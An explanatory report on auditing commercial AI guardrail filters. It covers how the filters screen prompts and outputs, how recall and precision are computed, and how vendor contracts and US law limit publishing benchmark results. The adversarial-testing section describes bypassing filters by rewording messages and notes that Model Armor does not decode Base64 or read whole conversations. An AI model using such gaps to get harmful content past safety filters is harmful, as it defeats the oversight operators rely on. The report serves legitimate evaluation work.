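# Independent Testing of Commercial AI Guardrail Products and Its Legal Obstacles

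## What is a guardrail product, and what would an independent audit of one examine?

A guardrail product is commercial software, or an API (an interface through which one program calls another), that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system and flags, blocks or edits them. Companies that build chatbots and AI agents use them to catch requests for dangerous help, hateful or sexual text, leaks of personal data, and prompt injection (text written to trick a language model into ignoring its instructions). Buyers rely largely on the vendor, the company that sells or hosts the product, for information about how well it works. Checking the vendor's claims requires an independent evaluator, a tester who has no financial stake in the result and whom the vendor can't control or stop from publishing.

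In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser (2026) counted more than a hundred products that cover the prompts, model traffic and other data an AI system handles while it runs. A smaller directory, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, listed 17 products in November 2026 and marked all of them "Lab: pending".

### One message, start to finish

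A user might ask a company's chatbot, "What should I do if I cut myself?", a question from Microsoft's developer training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*. The guardrail product first runs the question through classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as violence or self-harm. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models, all the policies the customer has enabled check the input at the same time to reduce delay, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If the input triggers any policy, the user gets a message the customer set up beforehand instead of a response from the model.

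If the prompt passes the product's checks, the model writes an answer and the product checks that too. It can replace a bad answer with a canned message or mask the sensitive part, such as a card number. A clean answer reaches the user unchanged. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the same sequence for its filter. For AI agents, which can search, send email or run code, Microsoft offers two more checks in preview, one on what the agent is about to send to a tool and one on what the tool sends back.

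At each checkpoint, the classifier produces a score, and the product compares it with a threshold that the customer can often set. In Microsoft's exercise, the student asks the question about the cut twice. Under the default filter, the model should answer normally. After the student moves every category to the highest blocking level, the filter may block the question as a possible reference to self-harm.

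The names of these settings mean different things in different products. In Google's Model Armor, "High" is the most lenient threshold and flags only content that the filter classifies as a near-certain violation. In Amazon's Bedrock, "High" is the strictest filter strength and blocks content that the classifier rates as harmful with even low confidence, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself. It labels "Low" the least restrictive level and "High" the most restrictive, but under its definitions "Low" flags everything from mild content upward and "High" flags only the most severe. Microsoft's scale also grades how severe the content is, whereas Google's and Amazon's grade how confident the classifier is. A reader therefore learns little from a test report that gives the setting only as "high".

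A verdict does not have to lead to a block, either. Prisma AIRS, a product of the security company Palo Alto Networks, returns "malicious" or "benign" along with an action. The examples in the company's *Use Cases* show that the action depends on a profile the customer configures. OpenAI's moderation API leaves the most discretion to the customer. It returns a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy.

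### What the filter is not

Most commercial language models are also trained to decline some requests, even without a filter. Microsoft's exercise includes a request for an offensive joke about Scotsmen. Under the default settings, the filter may let the request through and the model decline it. Under the strict settings, the filter should block the request. The user receives no joke in either case, so a tester who works only through the chat window can credit the filter with the model's refusals and overstate how much the filter catches.

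Conversely, OpenAI warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. The cleanest way to separate the filter's behavior from the model's is to send test messages straight to the filter with no model behind it, which Google and Amazon both make possible.

An open-weight filter differs from a hosted one in that its developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known example. A tester can keep one version of it on a private machine, run a million messages through it and look at the raw scores. A hosted filter usually gives outsiders only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see verdicts but cannot see the model, its training data or, sometimes, its scores. OpenAI's moderation API does return scores, which makes it more open than most hosted filters in this respect. Results for Llama Guard are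 therefore easier to reproduce, but they are weak evidence of how a commercial product that runs on a different model would perform.

### Who sells them

The large cloud platforms sell filters alongside the models they host. Amazon has Bedrock Guardrails, and Google has Model Armor, which also works with models hosted elsewhere. Microsoft has renamed its filter, Azure AI Content Safety, to Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane, according to a notice on its page *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025). Microsoft's technical documentation still uses the old name, so a buyer in late 2026 may see both.

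Security companies sell filters that work across platforms. One is Prisma AIRS, which inspects prompts, responses and tool calls, according to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Security*. Another prominent example is Lakera Guard. The firewall maker Check Point bought the start-up Lakera in September 2025, for $300 million according to Tredger (2025). It now calls the product Check Point AI Guardrails (Lakera Guard) and offers both a hosted version and one that customers run on their own servers (Check Point, 2026). Self-hosting mainly changes where the data goes and doesn't make the product open-weight.

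OpenAI's moderation API is one of a smaller number of free services. It takes text and images, and developers can use it on its own or request its scores along with a model's answer.

Guardrail products change owners often. Zeltser found that acquirers had already absorbed more than one in ten of the products in his catalogue. CalypsoAI's product has become F5 AI Guardrails, and Prompt Security belongs to SentinelOne. In September 2026, Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, acquired Guardrails AI, the company behind a popular open-source framework (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation and acquires Guardrails*). These changes matter to evaluators because a score published for "Lakera Guard" in early 2025 may not describe what Check Point sells under the new name, and nobody outside the company can tell without a version and a date.

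### Four numbers

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 messages through a filter. People have read all of them beforehand and judged 50 to be harmful. The results (invented here, to show the arithmetic) come out like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 40 of 59, or about 68%. Prevalence is the share of all messages that are harmful, 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

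Vendors and researchers sometimes report accuracy instead, which is the share of all verdicts that were correct. Here it is 97.1%, only slightly higher than the 95% that a filter would score if it never flagged anything.

Precision is the slippery one, because it depends on prevalence as much as on the filter. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for prevalence:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

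The same filter, with *r* at 80% and *f* at 2%, has a precision of about 98% on a test set that is half harmful. On live traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful, its precision falls to about 4%, so about 25 of every 26 flagged messages are harmless. A precision figure is close to useless without the prevalence of harmful messages in the data, and a test set with a large share of them will make almost any filter look precise.

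Recall and the false positive rate don't shift with prevalence in this way, but both rise when the threshold is set to flag more content. Google warns that its "Low and above" setting, which catches more, carries a high risk of false positives, and advises against using it for general content categories. Each pair of figures therefore describes only one setting. A vendor that quoted its recall at the strictest setting and its false positive rate at the most lenient would be describing performance that no single setting delivers.

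Sample size also matters. If a filter's measured recall is 80% on a test with only 50 harmful messages, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall is about 67% to 89%. Two filters that score 80% and 86% on such a test may be equally good.

### Four things called an audit

The simplest audit is a benchmark run. The tester sends a fixed set of labelled messages through the filter and fills in a table like the one above. If several products get the same messages at comparable settings, the comparison is fair for those messages, and someone else can repeat it. A benchmark can't show how the filter performs on a particular company's traffic or against tricks devised after the set was made. The results also depend on who decided which messages count as harmful. And the test isn't valid if the product was trained on the test messages, a problem known as contamination.

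In an adversarial test, people or programs repeatedly rewrite a harmful message until some version gets through. One success proves that the filter can be bypassed, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the tester was looking for failures. A search that finds nothing may only mean that the tester gave up early. The product's stated limits also affect how to interpret a success. Google says that Model Armor judges each message without the rest of the conversation and doesn't decode Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. An attacker who encodes a request in Base64 exploits a documented gap, and the classifier never receives readable text to judge. The buyer still needs to know whether the model behind the filter can read Base64.

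"Independently audited" on a vendor's website may refer to a review of the company's internal processes rather than a test of its filter. Google states that the infrastructure under Model Armor undergoes regular independent audits to keep its SOC 1/2/3 and ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. SOC reports cover a service company's controls, and ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. Such a review can give a customer good reason to trust the vendor with its data, but a vendor whose filter has a recall of 20% could pass it. A reviewer could ask more relevant questions, such as how the vendor labels its training data or what tests a new version has to pass before release. Even good answers would show only that the vendor has sensible habits, so someone would still have to measure the filter's performance.

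The remaining check tests a filter as one customer has configured it, and the vendors themselves recommend it. Google tells customers to test on a representative set of good and bad examples and to measure false positives on typical traffic. Model Armor's "Inspect only" mode logs what the filter would have caught without blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes an equivalent called detect mode.

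Only a check of this kind catches mistakes in the set-up, which are easy to make. In Microsoft's Foundry platform, a guardrail that a customer assigns to an agent completely overrides the guardrail on the underlying model. A team could carefully tune the model's violence filter, then deploy an agent whose own guardrail uses a different threshold and doesn't scan tool calls. The filter also might not be running. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the maker of a testing tool, points out that Google's Vertex platform can skip the screening and carry on when Model Armor is unavailable, so an unblocked answer doesn't prove that it was screened.

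Customers who test a filter themselves have trouble measuring recall. They can work out precision from a log of flagged messages, but to find the harmful messages that the filter missed, they have to read a sample of the unflagged ones. If one in a thousand of those is harmful, they would need to read about 50,000 messages to find 50 harmful ones, and few customers will read that many. Each customer's result also holds only for its own settings and users.

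### What makes an evaluator independent

An audit's independence depends partly on who pays for it. A tester who is paid by the vendor and hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A fee that doesn't depend on the score weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. Customers who pay for their own tests have less reason to be lenient, though a manager who has just signed a three-year contract may not want to find out that it was a mistake. A rival vendor benefits from a low score, which is one reason to be wary of the rankings that vendors publish.

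The choice of test data can matter more than the fee. A vendor that picks the test messages can pick ones its filter handles well, and may do so in good faith, because it will think of the same harms when testing the product as it did when building it. The usual protection is a held-out test set, which is kept from the vendor so that the product cannot have been trained on it. This is difficult with a hosted filter, because the test messages have to pass through the vendor's servers.

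The power to block publication also does damage, even when every tester is honest. If ten testers each try 50 harmful messages on a filter whose true recall is 80%, their scores will range from roughly 70% to 90% by luck alone. If the vendor then allows only the best two results to be published, the public record will show a recall of nearly 90%, although each published number will come from a properly run test and be accurately reported. Some vendors' contracts contain a benchmark clause, which forbids performance tests or sets conditions on running them or publishing the results.

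Getting more access to a guardrail product can make an auditor less independent. Anyone who can open an account can send messages and record the product's verdicts. Anything beyond this black-box access, such as a frozen version of the product or a look at the training data, has to come from the vendor, which can ask for something in return, including the right to read the draft before publication.

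## What do vendors' contracts let a tester do and publish?

A tester has to open an account and accept the vendor's contract before sending test messages to a hosted guardrail product. Amazon's contract lets customers test its filter, bring in outsiders and publish the results, on certain conditions. Palo Alto Networks also lets customers test its products but forbids them to publish the results. Google's and Check Point's contracts fall between these two.

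### Bans on publishing results

Bans on publishing test results come from the database industry. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a test that compared database systems by name, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then added a license term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other software companies copied the term, and engineers still call it a DeWitt clause.

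Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025), which covers all of the company's products, does not let customers "disclose, publish or otherwise make publicly available" any benchmark, performance or comparison test. The ban extends to tests by a contractor the customer hires. An older Palo Alto Networks agreement, a copy of which is on a Microsoft server, has nearly the same wording. The February 2025 agreement seems to be current, because the superseded license agreements in the company's *Legal Document Archive* stop at June 2022.

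A customer bound by this clause can still measure recall and false positives and act on the results. The clause blocks only the last step of an audit, disclosing the results to others. A hundred customers could each find the same flaw in a filter, and the next buyer would have to find it again. The clause is less clear about whether a customer may share a result privately, say with another hospital. The words "otherwise make publicly available" suggest the ban targets public disclosure, but "disclose" alone covers a private email, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against sending one.

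The ban also applies during the free 30-day evaluations that Palo Alto Networks offers. The use restrictions remain in force after the agreement ends, so a lab can't let its trial lapse and then publish. A separate clause forbids each side to use the other's name publicly without written permission, which would make even an anonymized comparison awkward once someone asked which products were in it.

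The penalties look severe at first. The agreement caps most liability at $1 million or the price of the product, whichever is greater, and the cap doesn't apply to breaches of the use restrictions. But another clause rules out damages for lost business, goodwill and profits, and those are the losses a bad score would cause. On a plain reading, then, the uncapped liability may not amount to much. Losing the product is the more realistic threat, because the company can end the agreement over a material breach, immediately if the customer can't undo it. A published score is hard to take back. (Whether a court would enforce such a ban at all is a matter for the law behind the contract.)

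A company's general terms also may not apply to every product. Google Cloud lets customers publish benchmarks of its services, except for two network security products, Cloud IDS and the Enterprise edition of Cloud NGFW. Both use threat detection technology from Palo Alto Networks, and the exception is worded almost identically to that company's own ban, so the ban may have been a condition of the license. The same passage makes no exception for Model Armor. Still, a buyer of any filter that runs on another company's technology should check for product-specific terms before relying on the general ones.

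### Who may run the test

Google lets a customer run benchmarks but not "permit a third party" to run them. This rules out the most useful arrangement for an independent audit, in which an outsider tests the filter as the customer has configured it.

By contrast, the benchmark clause in AWS's service terms (AWS, 2026, section 1.8) covers tests that customers perform themselves or "direct or permit any third party" to perform.

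Check Point's *Terms of Service* have no benchmark clause, but their general restrictions are still an obstacle to testers. Customers may not let others use the service, or use it themselves for the benefit of third parties. These terms appear to cover Lakera Guard, since they apply to everything Check Point sells except its firewall and management appliances and the software that comes with them. A customer that signed with Lakera before Check Point acquired it may have a different contract.

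Palo Alto Networks' contract allows contractors to use the product, but only if they provide IT services "solely for Customer's benefit". That probably covers a security consultant who tests the filter and reports privately to the customer, but not a lab that intends to inform the public, because the lab's work would also be for the public's benefit.

An outside tester can sometimes avoid the problem by opening its own account. It then becomes the customer, so Google's rule against third parties no longer applies. The same approach works with AWS. It's doubtful with Check Point, because a lab that tests a filter to inform other buyers is arguably using it for their benefit. Palo Alto Networks limits its cloud services to internal use for securing the customer's own infrastructure, so a university that subscribes only to study the product is arguably outside that license from the start.

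A separate account gives a weaker test, even where it is allowed. The lab can copy the customer's thresholds and categories, but it can't tell whether the customer forgot to switch the filter on for one of its agents.

Google also bars anyone from running or publishing a benchmark of its services on behalf of a "hyperscale public cloud provider" without Google's written consent, a restriction aimed at its largest rivals. Amazon therefore can't hire a university to test Model Armor unless Google agrees. A lab with research funding from Amazon or Microsoft would want to establish that the funder hadn't commissioned the test.

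### The conditions attached to publication

AWS and Google both require a published benchmark to include all the information needed to replicate it. This mostly helps readers, because a report that met the condition would have to give the date, the threshold and the exact settings, so they would know what a term like "high" meant.

The condition is much more of a problem for a tester with a held-out test set. Repeating a benchmark exactly requires the same messages, and once those are public the set is no longer held out. A lab could argue that describing how it wrote the messages and providing some samples is enough for a fair replication, but neither company defines the phrase precisely enough to settle whether it is. A cautious tester would retire each test set when the results come out and write a new one, which is expensive if people have to label every message by hand.

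AWS's terms go further than Google's. The tester must also send AWS the details needed to replicate a benchmark, and this duty begins when the customer performs the benchmark, even if the results are never published. Read literally, the terms cover even a company that briefly compares Bedrock's filter with a rival's for its own purposes. AWS seems unlikely to pursue customers over this, but a lab that plans to use the same secret messages in a series of tests has a real problem, because AWS could ask for them after the first round.

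Publishing enough detail for full replication is also a problem in adversarial testing. Attackers can use a list of the messages that got past a filter until the vendor fixes it, and security researchers usually withhold such details for a while. The two benchmark clauses don't allow for this delay. A tester could postpone the whole publication or publish a redacted version, but the redacted version would need the vendor's permission after all.

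The other condition is that a customer that benchmarks AWS services must let AWS benchmark the customer's products and publish the results, whatever the customer's own terms say. Google asks for the same right over the customer's publicly available products. A post on Hacklines suggests that Amazon might use its clause to answer competitors that have DeWitt clauses, and compares it to copyleft, the open-source licensing rule that people who build on shared code must share their own work on the same terms. If Palo Alto Networks benchmarked Amazon's filter, for example, AWS could cite its clause to publish tests of Prisma AIRS despite Palo Alto's ban.

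A university with nothing to sell gives up little by accepting reciprocity terms. The terms matter more to a start-up that sells both a filter and a benchmark of other companies' filters, and in that case they probably help the benchmark's readers.

### What happens to the test messages

The contract also affects what the vendor may do with the test messages. Google Cloud promises not to train AI models on customer data without permission. AWS lists the AI services whose content it may use for improvement. Bedrock isn't on the list, so that clause doesn't give AWS the right to train on messages sent to Bedrock's filter.

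Palo Alto Networks keeps more freedom, because it may improve its products with "Systems Data", which includes logs and the policy violations its products detect. A harmful test message that the filter catches very likely counts as a detected violation. The company promises not to train generative AI on systems data that identifies the customer, but a filter that only sorts messages into categories may not count as generative AI. A tester who sends a held-out test set through Prisma AIRS should therefore assume that at least the messages the filter flags won't stay held out.

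The hosted version of Check Point's filter retains data during the subscription and for three months afterwards, though customers can restrict how long it keeps prompts, according to Check Point's *Privacy Data Sheet* (2026). With the self-hosted version, personal data stays in the customer's environment unless Check Point needs it for support or another agreed service. Of the four vendors' options, self-hosting Check Point's filter is therefore the safest way to reuse a secret test set, provided the customer doesn't include the prompts in a support request.

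Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, and its *Master Services Agreement* lets it use anonymized data from the service for its own benchmarking.

### Limits on looking inside

Bans on reverse engineering mostly don't affect ordinary benchmark runs, which don't involve taking the product apart. They get in the way when a tester tries to explain a result. For example, if a filter scores 95% on a well-known public test set and 70% on new messages of the same kind, the tester may suspect that the filter was trained on the test set and want to check.

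Google Cloud forbids customers to reverse engineer its AI services and gives "using prompts to discover training data" as an example. AWS forbids attempts to extract its models or to reproduce their training data. The difference matters for testing a filter, which returns verdicts and so is unlikely to reproduce its training data. A tester might compare the filter's scores on old and new messages to learn about that data. AWS's clause seems to allow this, because the comparison doesn't reproduce anything. Google's wording fairly obviously covers it, although Google probably had in mind people who coax a chatbot into repeating private text. A tester who went ahead would be relying on a guess about what Google meant.

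Check Point's version is broader and bars customers from trying to discover the "underlying ideas or algorithms" of its technology by any means. A tester who finds, after a hundred attempts, that a filter ignores everything beyond a certain length has learned something about how the product works. Reporting that one message got through looks safe enough, but it is riskier to report the pattern, which would be more useful to customers.

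Bans on competitive use affect a different group of testers. Google bars customers from using its AI services to develop a similar or competing product. AWS bars them from using its AI services to generate content for the express purpose of training an AI model or developing a substantially similar one, unless the service permits it. Neither rule stops a lab from counting a filter's mistakes. But many of the people best equipped to test filters also build them, and a lab that used either company's filter verdicts to train its own open-weight filter would risk breaching its contract.

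Google's restrictions in this area apply to its "AI/ML Services." Google could class Model Armor as a security product instead, so a tester has to check Google's separate list of services to see whether it counts as an AI/ML Service.

Section 50.12 of the AWS terms, which covers Bedrock, does not ban attempts to get around safety filters. Readers can easily come away thinking the terms do, probably because of a passage on copyright two sections earlier. There, AWS promises to defend customers of certain AI services against claims that the output infringes someone's rights, but withdraws the promise if the customer interfered with the available filters or failed to turn them on. Google attaches a similar condition to its own promise. A tester who breaks one of these conditions loses some legal cover but does not breach the contract by doing so.

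In addition to their service terms, AWS binds customers of its AI services to its Responsible AI Policy, and Google applies its Prohibited Use Policy to its generative AI services. Either policy could ban evading filters, so anyone planning an adversarial test has to read these policies too.

More contracts apply when there is a model behind the filter. A third-party model on Bedrock comes with its developer's own terms. Bedrock may also run automated abuse detection that looks for harmful content, and a good test set contains a lot of it. If it detects apparent child sexual abuse material, AWS may report it to the authorities. Sending messages to the filter alone avoids the model developer's terms.

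### Previews

Vendors often release new features as previews, or betas, before making them generally available. Independent testing would be especially valuable at that stage because the vendor could still fix any problems the testers found.

AWS claims ownership of any observations about a beta service that customers report to it. Customers may use their own observations only for internal evaluation. They must keep those observations confidential, along with any other information about the beta, including its existence. Taken literally, the terms would make even the existence of a preview that AWS has announced confidential. Access to the beta ends when the general version is released, so a tester who found a flaw has to repeat the test on that version before publishing.

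Google's preview terms contain no secrecy clause of this kind. They apply the rules for ordinary services to previews, so the permission to publish benchmarks appears to carry over. But Google can change a preview without notice, so a published score may soon be out of date. Check Point licenses betas for evaluation only and may ask customers to sign a separate agreement, which could contain any terms. Palo Alto Networks applies its usual publication ban and tells customers not to base a purchase on a feature they tried before its general release.

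### The four contracts compared

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Check Point | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail product | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor | AI Guardrails (Lakera Guard) | Prisma AIRS |
| Date of terms | May 11, 2026 | Undated, no earlier than February 18, 2026 | Undated, version 1.20 | February 2025 |
| May the customer publish results? | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No clause on the subject | No |
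| May the customer bring in an outside tester? | Yes | No | No | Only a contractor working solely for the customer |
| Who must receive the method? | Readers and AWS | Readers | No duty | No duty |
| May the vendor test the customer's products in return? | Yes | Yes, if publicly available | No clause | No clause |
| Limits on looking inside | No extracting models or reproducing training data | No reverse engineering, including prompts to discover training data (AI/ML Services only) | No discovering underlying ideas or algorithms | No reverse engineering, except where the law expressly permits it |
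| Limits on competitive use | No generating content to train AI models or build a substantially similar one | No developing a similar or competing product (AI/ML Services only) | No products containing Check Point's ideas, unless independently developed | No derivative works |
| Previews | Observations are confidential | No separate secrecy clause | Separate agreement possible | Publication ban applies |

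These are standard terms. A large buyer may have negotiated different ones, and the public wouldn't necessarily know.

### A hospital asks a university to test its filter

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has a chatbot that books appointments and answers questions about bills. Patients complain that it refuses to discuss ordinary subjects, such as the cost of a breast scan. The hospital suspects the chatbot's filter and asks a university lab to measure the filter's recall and false positive rate, then publish the results for other hospitals to use. The lab wants to work in the hospital's account, using the hospital's real settings and a sample of real patient messages.

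If the filter is Amazon's, the contract allows the hospital to give the lab access and the lab to run the test. But anyone replicating the false positive rate on real patient traffic would need the patient messages, which the hospital can't release. On a strict reading of the replication rule, the hospital therefore can't publish that rate, probably the number other hospitals most want, without asking AWS to accept less disclosure. The lab can still write artificial messages that resemble the real ones and publish the results for that set.

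Under Google's terms, the lab can't use the hospital's account. The hospital could run the test itself, with messages and instructions from the lab, and publish the results under the same replication rule. This is consistent with the wording of the terms, though a lawyer might argue that the lab is still conducting the test. The result would also be weaker, because readers would have to trust the hospital to run every message and report any embarrassing results. Alternatively, the lab could open its own Google account, copy the hospital's settings and publish in its own name. That would be a cleaner test of the filter, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes in the hospital's set-up.

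Google also prohibits customers from using its generative AI services for clinical purposes, although it allows scheduling and other administrative work. If a hospital's billing chatbot runs on one of those services and has started giving advice about symptoms, a published test could reveal that the hospital is breaking its contract. The hospital might therefore refuse to take part in a study.

Check Point's contract doesn't let the lab use the hospital's account to test the filter, but no clause forbids publication. The hospital could run the lab's messages itself, since it plainly has its own purposes for doing so, and publish afterwards. Check Point could object that the test also served other hospitals. That objection seems weak when the hospital has a real complaint to investigate, and a short email asking for consent before the test would settle the matter.

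If the filter is Prisma AIRS, the lab can test it as the hospital's contractor and give the hospital a confidential report, but it can't publish the results. If the lab published them anyway, the hospital would be in breach of its contract, because the ban covers tests by contractors, and would lose its filter. The hospital can ask Palo Alto Networks for permission, but the company may well grant it only for a good score.

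A lab that wanted to compare all four products for hospitals would therefore need a different arrangement with each vendor, and its comparison might still lack results for one product. Readers would not know whether that product was the best or the worst of the four.

### When a vendor closes the account

A tester may never see a lawsuit. The vendor can simply close the account, and harmful test messages look much like an attack.

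Most of the evidence that vendors' terms discourage testing concerns companies that make AI models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argued that leading AI developers' terms, and the way the developers enforced them, discouraged safety research. Some researchers feared that they would lose their accounts or face legal action. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, 2024) reported that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned Southen after he published images from the generator that closely resembled scenes from films. He opened a new account, and the company banned him again.

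The Midjourney case is weak evidence about guardrail products because Midjourney isn't one, the dispute was about copyright, and a single case can't show how often suspensions happen. A count of suspensions would also miss researchers who drop projects for fear of losing their accounts, a fear that Longpre and colleagues described. There seems to be no published count of suspensions among people who test commercial filters.

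Since 2024 the main proposal for protecting researchers has been the safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research. The suspension and termination clauses in the four vendors' current terms make no exception for such research. Google Cloud may suspend a customer's use of an AI service immediately on suspicion of reverse engineering or competitive use. Palo Alto Networks may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer is using a product in a way that its documentation doesn't cover and that is likely to cause harm, and it promises to restore access once the customer resolves the problem. When AWS objects to a customer's content, it normally gives the customer notice and two business days to remove the content, but it can act without notice if the content is illegal or may threaten its services.

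Check Point's agreement has conflicting termination terms. One sentence lets Check Point end the agreement if the customer hasn't fixed a breach within 30 days. The next says the agreement ends immediately and without notice if the customer fails to comply with any material term.

If a vendor suspends a university's account, the university loses a month and has to email the vendor to sort it out. The hospital has more to lose, because the account it is testing also protects its patients' chatbot. If the vendor suspends that account, the hospital must take the chatbot down or run it unfiltered. It can reduce this risk by testing from a second account, if the vendor treats the two separately, but then it is no longer testing the account that protects the chatbot.

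## Which laws stand behind those contracts, and what do they protect?

Two US courts have come close to deciding whether a vendor could enforce a license term like Palo Alto Networks', which bans publishing test results. The vendor lost in both cases, but neither court ruled that such bans are void in general.

### A ban printed on a disk

In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls, including one from Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software. The magazine had apparently asked for permission to publish the review, and the company had refused. When the firewall did badly, Network Associates protested and quoted a notice on its disks and download page. Under the words "rules and regulations", the notice forbade customers to disclose benchmark results or publish reviews without the company's consent.

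New York's attorney general sued the company. Network Associates replied that it had never enforced the notice, and it submitted other companies' licenses to show that such bans were normal in the industry. The judge ruled against it in January 2003 on a narrow point, as FindLaw's *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc.* shows. The company's license agreement contained no ban on reviews and stated that it was the entire agreement. A customer who read both documents could reasonably conclude that the "rules and regulations" came from some law outside the contract. That made the notice deceptive under New York's consumer protection law. The attorney general didn't have to show that anyone had been fooled, only that the wording could deceive people.

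The judge banned the notice and ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' warning before restricting the publication of tests again. She also called the notice unenforceable but, as CITP Blog's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* pointed out, didn't explain why. She may have meant only what the attorney general had argued, that the license itself excluded the notice.

Palo Alto Networks puts its ban in the license agreement, where few readers would mistake it for a government regulation. The New York ruling would therefore be of little help to a customer who wanted to defy the ban.

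### CrowdStrike tries to stop a test

A dispute over Falcon, security software that detects attacks on computers, is a closer parallel to an audit of a guardrail product. Falcon's maker, CrowdStrike, hired the testing company NSS Labs in 2016 to test it privately. CrowdStrike objected to how NSS ran the test, and NSS did more testing. NSS then announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. According to CrowdStrike, NSS got the software for the public test from a customer, Constellation, although CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from giving third parties access and prohibited "any competitive analysis".

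On February 10, 2017, four days before NSS was due to present its report at a large security conference, CrowdStrike asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware to block publication. The court refused in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*

CrowdStrike's contract claim was weak because its agreement with NSS only barred NSS from using confidential information from the private test, and the judge wasn't convinced that NSS had used any. CrowdStrike also accused NSS of interfering with Constellation's contract. That claim requires an outsider to know about the contract and intentionally help cause a breach. NSS replied that it had never had to click through CrowdStrike's terms to use the software, and the judge found no evidence that NSS knew of Constellation's contract. Any breach was also in the past, so a court order couldn't prevent it.

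The judge then compared the harm each side faced. CrowdStrike could answer an inaccurate report in public. A delay would be hard for NSS to recover from, because security products change so fast that nobody would care about old results. Its business would also be at risk if any vendor that disliked its methods could block a report.

The ruling is encouraging for testers, but less so for those who have read the contract. NSS argued that it didn't know the terms. In the hypothetical case of the hospital and the university lab, a lab that had read the hospital's contract couldn't argue that. The hospital would also be exposed to a breach claim, since the judge observed that if CrowdStrike's allegations were true, it was Constellation that had broken its contract. The ruling also dealt only with an emergency request, so CrowdStrike could still seek damages later.

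No court reached a final judgment. According to the trade publication SearchSecurity, the companies settled in May 2019, and NSS retracted its results, apologized, and said that its test had been incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". An apology made as part of a confidential settlement is poor evidence of who was right. But if the statement was accurate, the judge had been too generous in describing the data as "likely true". Someone testing a guardrail product could make the equivalent mistake by leaving a category switched off or using the wrong threshold, and a tester who records every setting can answer that accusation much better.

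NSS had meanwhile turned to competition law. In 2018 it sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards body, alleging that the vendors used license agreements to restrict independent comparisons, according to Global Legal Post's *Cybersecurity firms in antitrust spat over product testing practices*. A federal judge in California dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. A tester bringing a similar claim over guardrail products would need evidence of harm to buyers, such as higher prices or worse products, not just evidence of its own lost work.

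### A statute that protects reviews by individuals

The Delaware judge also cited the U.S. *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*, then a new law, as a sign that the public has an interest in product tests. The act voids any term in a standard-form contract that prohibits or restricts a review or "performance assessment" of goods or services, and it makes offering a contract with such a term unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the act.

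The Act probably does not void bans like Palo Alto Networks' when the customer is an organization. It protects only "an individual who is party to a form contract", meaning a contract that the seller imposed on that individual without a real chance to negotiate. A hospital or a university is not an individual in the usual legal sense. The law firm ZwillGen concluded in *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms* that contracts between businesses are probably outside the Act. The Delaware judge's summary of the Act left out the word "individual", but the judge used the Act only to show where the public interest lay and never decided whether it covered NSS.

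A researcher who opens a cloud account in her own name, on terms she can't negotiate, has a better argument. The Act covers terms that restrict reviews as well as terms that forbid them, so she might challenge AWS's and Google's requirement that she publish everything needed to repeat her test. She might also challenge AWS's claim to own customers' observations about its beta services, since the Act voids terms that take away customers' rights in their feedback. AWS would presumably rely on the Act's exception for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which seems to fit an unreleased product well.

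She would have to be the customer herself. If her university paid for the account and she used it for her job, the vendor could argue that the university was the party to the contract. The Act also leaves defamation claims intact, so it does not protect someone who publishes a false result from such a claim.

### When breaking the terms could be a crime

Breaking a contract is not normally a crime, but it could be one under a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The Act punishes anyone who uses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". It also lets companies sue over certain losses. A vendor's terms set out what it authorizes, so under that reading, a customer who ran a forbidden benchmark on a hosted filter would violate the Act.

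The Supreme Court rejected much of that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, against his department's rules. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse access they have. The court left open whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can. That question matters less for an ordinary benchmark run, because a paying customer sends messages to the part of the system that the vendor opened to customers.

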